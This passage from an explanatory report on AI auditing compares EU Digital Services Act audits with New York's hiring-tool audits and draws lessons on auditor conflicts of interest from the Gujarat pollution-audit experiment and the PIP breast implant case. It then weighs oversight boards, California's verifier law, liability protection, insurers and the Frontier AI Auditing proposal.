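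A supplementary law, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436, sets out how the audits work. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the stricter of the two levels in ISAE 3000. For each duty, there are three possible conclusions:

- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor has remarks about the benchmarks it used or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion.
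- Negative: the platform did not comply.

The auditor then combines the conclusions on each legal duty into an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. A platform that met 39 of 40 duties would therefore get the same overall grade as one that met none. A reader has to go through the conclusions duty by duty, because a count of negative opinions across the industry would be a poor measure of how well platforms behave.

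If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to report what it will do, and must give its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The platform sends the audit report to the Commission and its national regulator and publishes it within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information from the public version.

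### Who did the European audits, and against what benchmarks

The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act came out in November 2024. Large professional firms did much of the work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, one of the main auditors of hiring tools under New York's Local Law 144, audited Wikipedia, but the two laws generally attracted different kinds of auditor. When *Auditing Work* was written, the management consulting firms that offered audits under the Digital Services Act were not doing any under Local Law 144.

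Critics of the European audits have focused on the lack of benchmarks. The Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks through measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but it does not specify how much harm a recommender system may cause or how much a measure must reduce it. Other duties are easy to check. For example, an auditor can open the app, look for a feed that does not rely on profiling, and test whether it ignores the user's history.

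Under the delegated regulation, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. A video platform might judge its protection of teenagers by how many harmful videos teenagers report. This measure has the same weakness as counting doctors' complaints about the notes tool. The auditor may criticise the benchmark but has no official one to replace it with. Two auditors could also accept different benchmarks for the same duty, which makes it hard to compare TikTok with YouTube.

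It is also unclear how much the audits have added to enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, over X's blue checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened that case two years earlier and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. It did not need the audits to find the violations, though they may have supplied useful evidence later.

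### Which differences mattered

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is covered | The employer | The European Commission |
| Who may audit | Anyone without a role in the tool or a financial interest in the employer or vendor | An independent organisation with proven expertise and limits on its other work for the platform |
| What the auditor assesses | Impact ratios by sex and race, with no pass mark | Compliance with a long list of duties, many without a measure |
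| Access | Whatever the employer and vendor provide | All relevant data and premises |
| Who receives the report | Nobody; the employer posts a summary | The Commission and a national regulator, then the public |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

New York employers' discretion over whether the law covers their tools probably explains most of the difference in how many audits became public. Anyone with the Commission's list could notice if a designated platform failed to publish a report, but New York has no such list. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit, but it would also require audits for some tools that hardly affect anyone's chances.

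New York's law specifies a calculation but sets no limit on the result, while the EU's law imposes duties but often gives no way to measure compliance. New York's approach lets outsiders check the arithmetic and compare results, which is how researchers found so many faults in the audits. Wright and colleagues suggest adding a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would require employers to act on a bad result, but it would also give them a stronger reason to choose flattering data, so a minimum would need stricter rules on data.

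A fixed formula that suits one product can also mislead for another. If the notes tool wrote correct drafts for 98% of native speakers and 96% of patients with a strong accent, the impact ratio would be 0.98, which looks fair, even though faulty drafts would be twice as common in the second group.

New York's experience also suggests that a regulator needs both access to audits and the skill to evaluate them. The department and the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies' audits and reached very different conclusions. A central archive would have helped researchers and applicants, but the department would still have missed most of the potential problems if it had read the reports the same way.

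The effect of a penalty depends on the chance of having to pay it. An employer that saw a 1% chance of a full year's fines would face an expected cost of about $5,500, which could be less than the price of an audit. The maximum EU fine for a platform with an annual turnover of €100 billion would be €6 billion. The Commission has shown that it will impose fines, though the one it gave X was far below the maximum.

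These explanations are hard to separate because the laws differ in all of these respects, and also in scale. The Commission supervises a few dozen services, most of them owned by companies with large legal departments, while New York City has many thousands of employers. If a law on note-drafting tools placed the duty on every hospital and small practice, regulators would face New York's problem of supervising many organizations. Placing the duty on suppliers could avoid much of this problem, because there are fewer of them, they are easier to list, and they hold more of the data an auditor needs.

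## Can auditors paid by their clients be trusted, and who should oversee them?

A notes supplier that wants a certificate chooses the certifier, pays its fee and can hire a different one next time. An auditor who reports a serious problem is therefore more likely to lose the client than one who overlooks it. This incentive can affect the result even without a bribe. If suppliers learn which certifiers are lenient, those certifiers will get more business, and the strict ones will have to relax their standards or lose clients.

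ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from consulting for their clients, which removes one conflict of interest but not the one created by client fees. Evaluators that don't sell certificates can also depend on the companies they examine. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Few evaluators could afford such an inquiry without the company's help, though that help doesn't make METR's findings wrong.

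### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. The auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

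The system's formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify those that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

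Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
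2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

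The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants still under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems, so the new incentives had changed how the same auditors behaved.

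About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants improved most, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each change needs the others. A higher fee without repeat readings would let auditors pocket the extra money, and repeat readings would do less good if plants could still pick a lenient auditor.

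### Would the same reform work for AI?

A health service could try something similar with note-drafting tools. Suppliers would pay into a fund, which would assign each one a qualified auditor at random. The auditor would compare 300 drafts with their recordings, and a second team would re-check a random 60 of them. If the auditor had knowingly passed ten drafts with serious errors, the second team would have about a 90% chance of drawing at least one of them. The chance would fall to 20% if the auditor had passed only one.

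The re-check would be less clear-cut than in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants with the same methods. Two honest clinicians can disagree about whether an error is serious, so the second team would need to look for a pattern of lenient grades. For an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the second team could pull the same complaint files but might reasonably judge the supplier's impact assessment differently.

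Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their pollution because they expected this regulator to receive more reliable reports. A notes supplier with a bad audit might lose some sales, but only if hospitals saw the report. Random assignment also works only if suppliers can't opt out. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted no audit report each year, and the reform did not clearly change that share.

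The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Accredited AI certifiers may start from a better position than Gujarat's auditors, because minimum audit times make it harder to sell an audit for less than it costs to do. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI auditors give false or lenient reports. The closest evidence comes from the New York State Comptroller, who found potential problems in published audits of hiring tools.

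### The breast implants that passed their audits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had approved the manufacturer's procedures. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the certifier's role as checking those procedures, not testing finished implants, and says PIP gave its auditors extensive false documentation. French criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of fraud and treated TÜV as one of the victims.

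Civil courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should have noticed. In Germany, a patient named Schmitt lost in two courts before the highest civil court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CMS, *PIP-case*, 2017). In February 2017 the EU court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Wery's *Dispositif médical non conforme* (2017) explains that the manufacturer is responsible first, but the notified body can also be liable.

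German courts dismissed every claim. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 decisions in its favour there.

French courts have ruled both ways on whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay, but the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned the ruling in 2015. In a later group of cases, the same appeal court found TÜV liable. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 others whose documents did not establish that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). At €3,000 each, the amount reported in DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the payments would come to about €40 million. The judges said TÜV should have seen that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. Three months later, a Paris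 court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

France's highest court ruled on four of these appeals in May 2023, but accounts of the result differ. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland said the court had quashed part or all of the judgments and sent the case to an appeal court in Lyon. These accounts could both be accurate if the court upheld the finding of fault but reopened other questions. No Lyon judgment appears to have been reported. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, later French rulings held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced visits, or visits prompted by the facts.

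These rulings are about what a careful auditor should have checked, not whether TÜV went easy on PIP to keep a client. A randomly assigned auditor who read the same false documents could have made the same mistake. A better safeguard is to compare the client's records with evidence that is harder to fake. At the notes supplier, an auditor could check the release records against invoices from the language model's provider. If the invoices show a new model from March and the supplier has no record of testing it until June, doctors used an untested version for three months.

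An independent auditor can also miss a danger outside the audit's scope. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) points out that an auditor had examined a factory there against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure.

### Accreditation bodies and oversight boards

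The Gujarat reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who re-checked the work. Most proposals for AI auditing leave at least one of these unchanged.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited certification | The client | The client | The accreditation body, by observing some audits |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges |
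| Oversight board for auditors | The client | The client | The board |
| California's designated verifiers | The client | Usually the client | No routine re-check |
| Public auditors | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Another public body, if the law provides for one |
| Insurers | The insurer | The client, through its premium | The insurer, if it has enough claims to compare |

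Accreditation is the easiest remedy to extend because it already exists. Accreditation bodies could have a second auditor repeat part of an audit instead of only observing the first auditor. But they have a similar conflict of interest, since certifiers usually pay them and can sometimes choose which body accredits them.

Professional codes can deal with narrower conflicts. California's AB 1405 will bar auditors from evaluating systems they helped build and from assigning anyone who worked for the client on the same matter in the previous 12 months. They must disclose gaps in the evidence, keep their records for ten years and let employees report misconduct to the state. But according to CalMatters, the law does not treat reasonable payment from the client as a conflict in itself.

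Gujarat's experience casts doubt on whether such rules are enough, because the state already had certified auditors, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of disqualification. They can still help if somebody checks the auditors' work, but enforcement costs money. CalMatters reports that California estimated the register in a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out small specialists.

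An oversight board would regulate auditors directly. In 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB, a private non-profit, decides who may do these audits, investigates auditors and fines them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for the most advanced AI. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

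A board that oversees AI auditors would still let clients choose who audits them. When Congress created the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A board for AI would also have less to enforce than the PCAOB, because AI has no equivalent of accounting's detailed rules. It could start by checking basic things, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and drew the sample at random. An auditor who invents results should be punishable even if experts still disagree about the best test.

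### California's designated verifiers

Under SB 813, California will designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria, so a hospital is unlikely to find a designated verifier soon.

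The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any company to hire a verifier. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct pressure on the verifier, though the company can still hire a more lenient one next year. The state must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, which it could use against those that mislead the public.

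The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of the law that would have created a seven-member commission to set safety standards. It argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to do this for every industry. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise but gives the companies a say in how verifiers will assess them.

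TechNet, a technology trade group, warned of a patchwork of conflicting state rules and pointed to a similar proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. One answer would be a national licence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), two members of Congress released a discussion draft in June 2026 under which a federal centre would license verifiers and could suspend them. The draft would require large developers of the most advanced AI to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Illinois already requires yearly audits of such developers, but its law creates no licence for auditors.

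The notes supplier would probably fall outside all of these audit requirements. California also defines a "covered AI audit" narrowly, as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary comparison of drafts with recordings would not count unless it served that purpose.

### Should certification protect a supplier in court?

The first versions of SB 813 offered companies much more in return for certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how that protection shrank. Suppose the notes tool leaves out a penicillin allergy, another doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient sues the supplier:

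- In the first version, the supplier could have defended itself by showing that the tool was certified when the injury happened.
- A later version presumed that the supplier of a certified tool had taken reasonable care. The patient could still have won by proving otherwise.
- The final law makes an audit done to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The supplier can present it as evidence, and the court decides how much it is worth.

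Supporters of legal protection make a good argument that more suppliers would seek certification if it reduced their risk of a lawsuit. Audits are expensive, and a supplier that gets nothing in return may not buy one. The protection could help small companies most, because a single large claim might bankrupt them.

But if every certificate gave the same protection, a strong legal shield would give suppliers more reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The shield would also move the cost of a mistake from the supplier to the injured patient, who had no part in choosing the certifier. Even a presumption that the supplier took care could be hard to overcome, since the evidence of carelessness is usually in the supplier's own files. The final version avoids most of these problems, though it gives suppliers less reason to volunteer.

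PIP dissolved after the scandal, leaving TÜV as one of the few defendants with money, which raises the question of whether certifiers should pay damages. A small AI company could disappear in the same way. Making certifiers liable would give them a strong reason to be careful, but it could raise their fees and drive out smaller firms. A court could limit that effect by holding a certifier liable only if it ignored warning signs or skipped required checks.

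### Public auditors and insurers

Government auditors don't need to please the company they examine to get paid, and they may have legal powers to demand records. But governments often struggle to match the salaries of AI companies, and public auditors can face political pressure. Gujarat turned to private auditors because public inspections had failed, and New York City's own staff missed most of the potential problems in its hiring-tool audits.

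Governments could instead check auditors' work, which is the task private auditors are worst placed to do. A small public team could repeat a random sample of tests each year without auditing every product. In Gujarat, this part of the reform required repeat readings at only 20% of plants. A government would still need to pay for experts, such as clinicians to review drafts from the notes tool.

An insurer has a financial reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the product causes a covered loss. The insurer could charge the supplier more if the product's error rate is high, or refuse cover until an auditor has tested the latest version. AIUC already combines certification and insurance. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. They also want public buyers to require the most advanced AI developers to carry explicit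 cover for those risks.

An insurer cares about the claims it has to pay, which don't reflect all the harm that patients suffer. If a note omits an allergy and this delays someone's treatment, there will be no claim unless somebody traces the delay to the note. New AI products also have little claims history, so an insurer may have to guess what premium to charge. These problems are smaller where losses are frequent and easy to trace. For the notes tool, a company that insures many hospitals might be the first to see a pattern, because it could compare claims from hospitals that use different suppliers.

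### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these remedies in a plan for auditing "frontier" AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, such as model internals, governance records and staff interviews. They would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. The audits would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of data or models, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

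The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 represents the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of the company's risks. It would be the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
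- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require methods that do not exist yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

A scale like this could prevent some confusion over certificates. PIP's auditors relied on documents the company gave them, which looked convincing. A buyer who knew that would have had more reason to ask for an independent test.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of accepting the developer's. Accreditation would have several tiers, with endorsements for specialties. Legal safe harbours would protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith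 and follow established practice.

The proposal is less definite about the main conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues say that other ways of paying auditors "should also be urgently explored", but their next steps do not require random assignment or a central fund. They suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent checks on the quality of audits. These checks could serve some of the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat readings, as long as AI companies did not choose which audits to check.

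Several of the 48 contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and two work for AIUC. These organisations could benefit from more demand for audits. The contributors do not necessarily endorse every part of the proposal.

Some parts would suit ordinary products well. An audit of the notes tool could state the assumptions behind its result and expire automatically if the supplier changed the language model. Auditors could earn an endorsement in health care, and public hospitals could demand an audit before they buy. Brundage and colleagues recommend strong requirements for public purchases in health. A standard report would also help hospitals compare suppliers.

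Other parts would be excessive. An auditor of the notes tool has little reason to examine how the supplier allocates computing power, and ruling out deception across the whole company would probably cost more than a small supplier could afford. The money would be better spent on testing more drafts, particularly those for patients who speak through an interpreter.

### Mandatory testing and the charge of regulatory capture

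Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside testing to be compulsory for the most powerful models. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compared these models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block a release that fails high safety standards. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators be largely free to publish their criticisms, and that government or pooled funding keep them financially independent of any one developer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training.

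David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic already works with outside evaluators and could afford more testing, while a new competitor might not. Anthropic would also benefit if the required tests resembled those it already does.

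A rule can help a large company and still protect the public, so the details matter more than who proposed it. Illinois limits its audit requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most new competitors. Pooled funding would give Anthropic less influence over its evaluators than it has when it hires them. The risk of capture would be greater if the largest companies wrote the tests or chose who could run them.

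A revenue threshold works less well for products like the notes tool, because a missing allergy is just as dangerous when the supplier is small. But as Faveri and Auld note, the fixed cost of an audit can keep small companies out of a market. A €40,000 audit would take 8% of the revenue of a supplier with €500,000 in annual sales, and 0.04% for one with €100 million.

A central fund could spread the cost of audits. If 30 suppliers had combined sales of €400 million and each needed a €40,000 audit, a levy of 0.3% of sales would cover all of them. A supplier with sales of €500,000 would pay €1,500, and one with sales of €100 million would pay €300,000. The larger supplier could fairly complain that it was subsidising its competitors, and might ask for a cap on its share.
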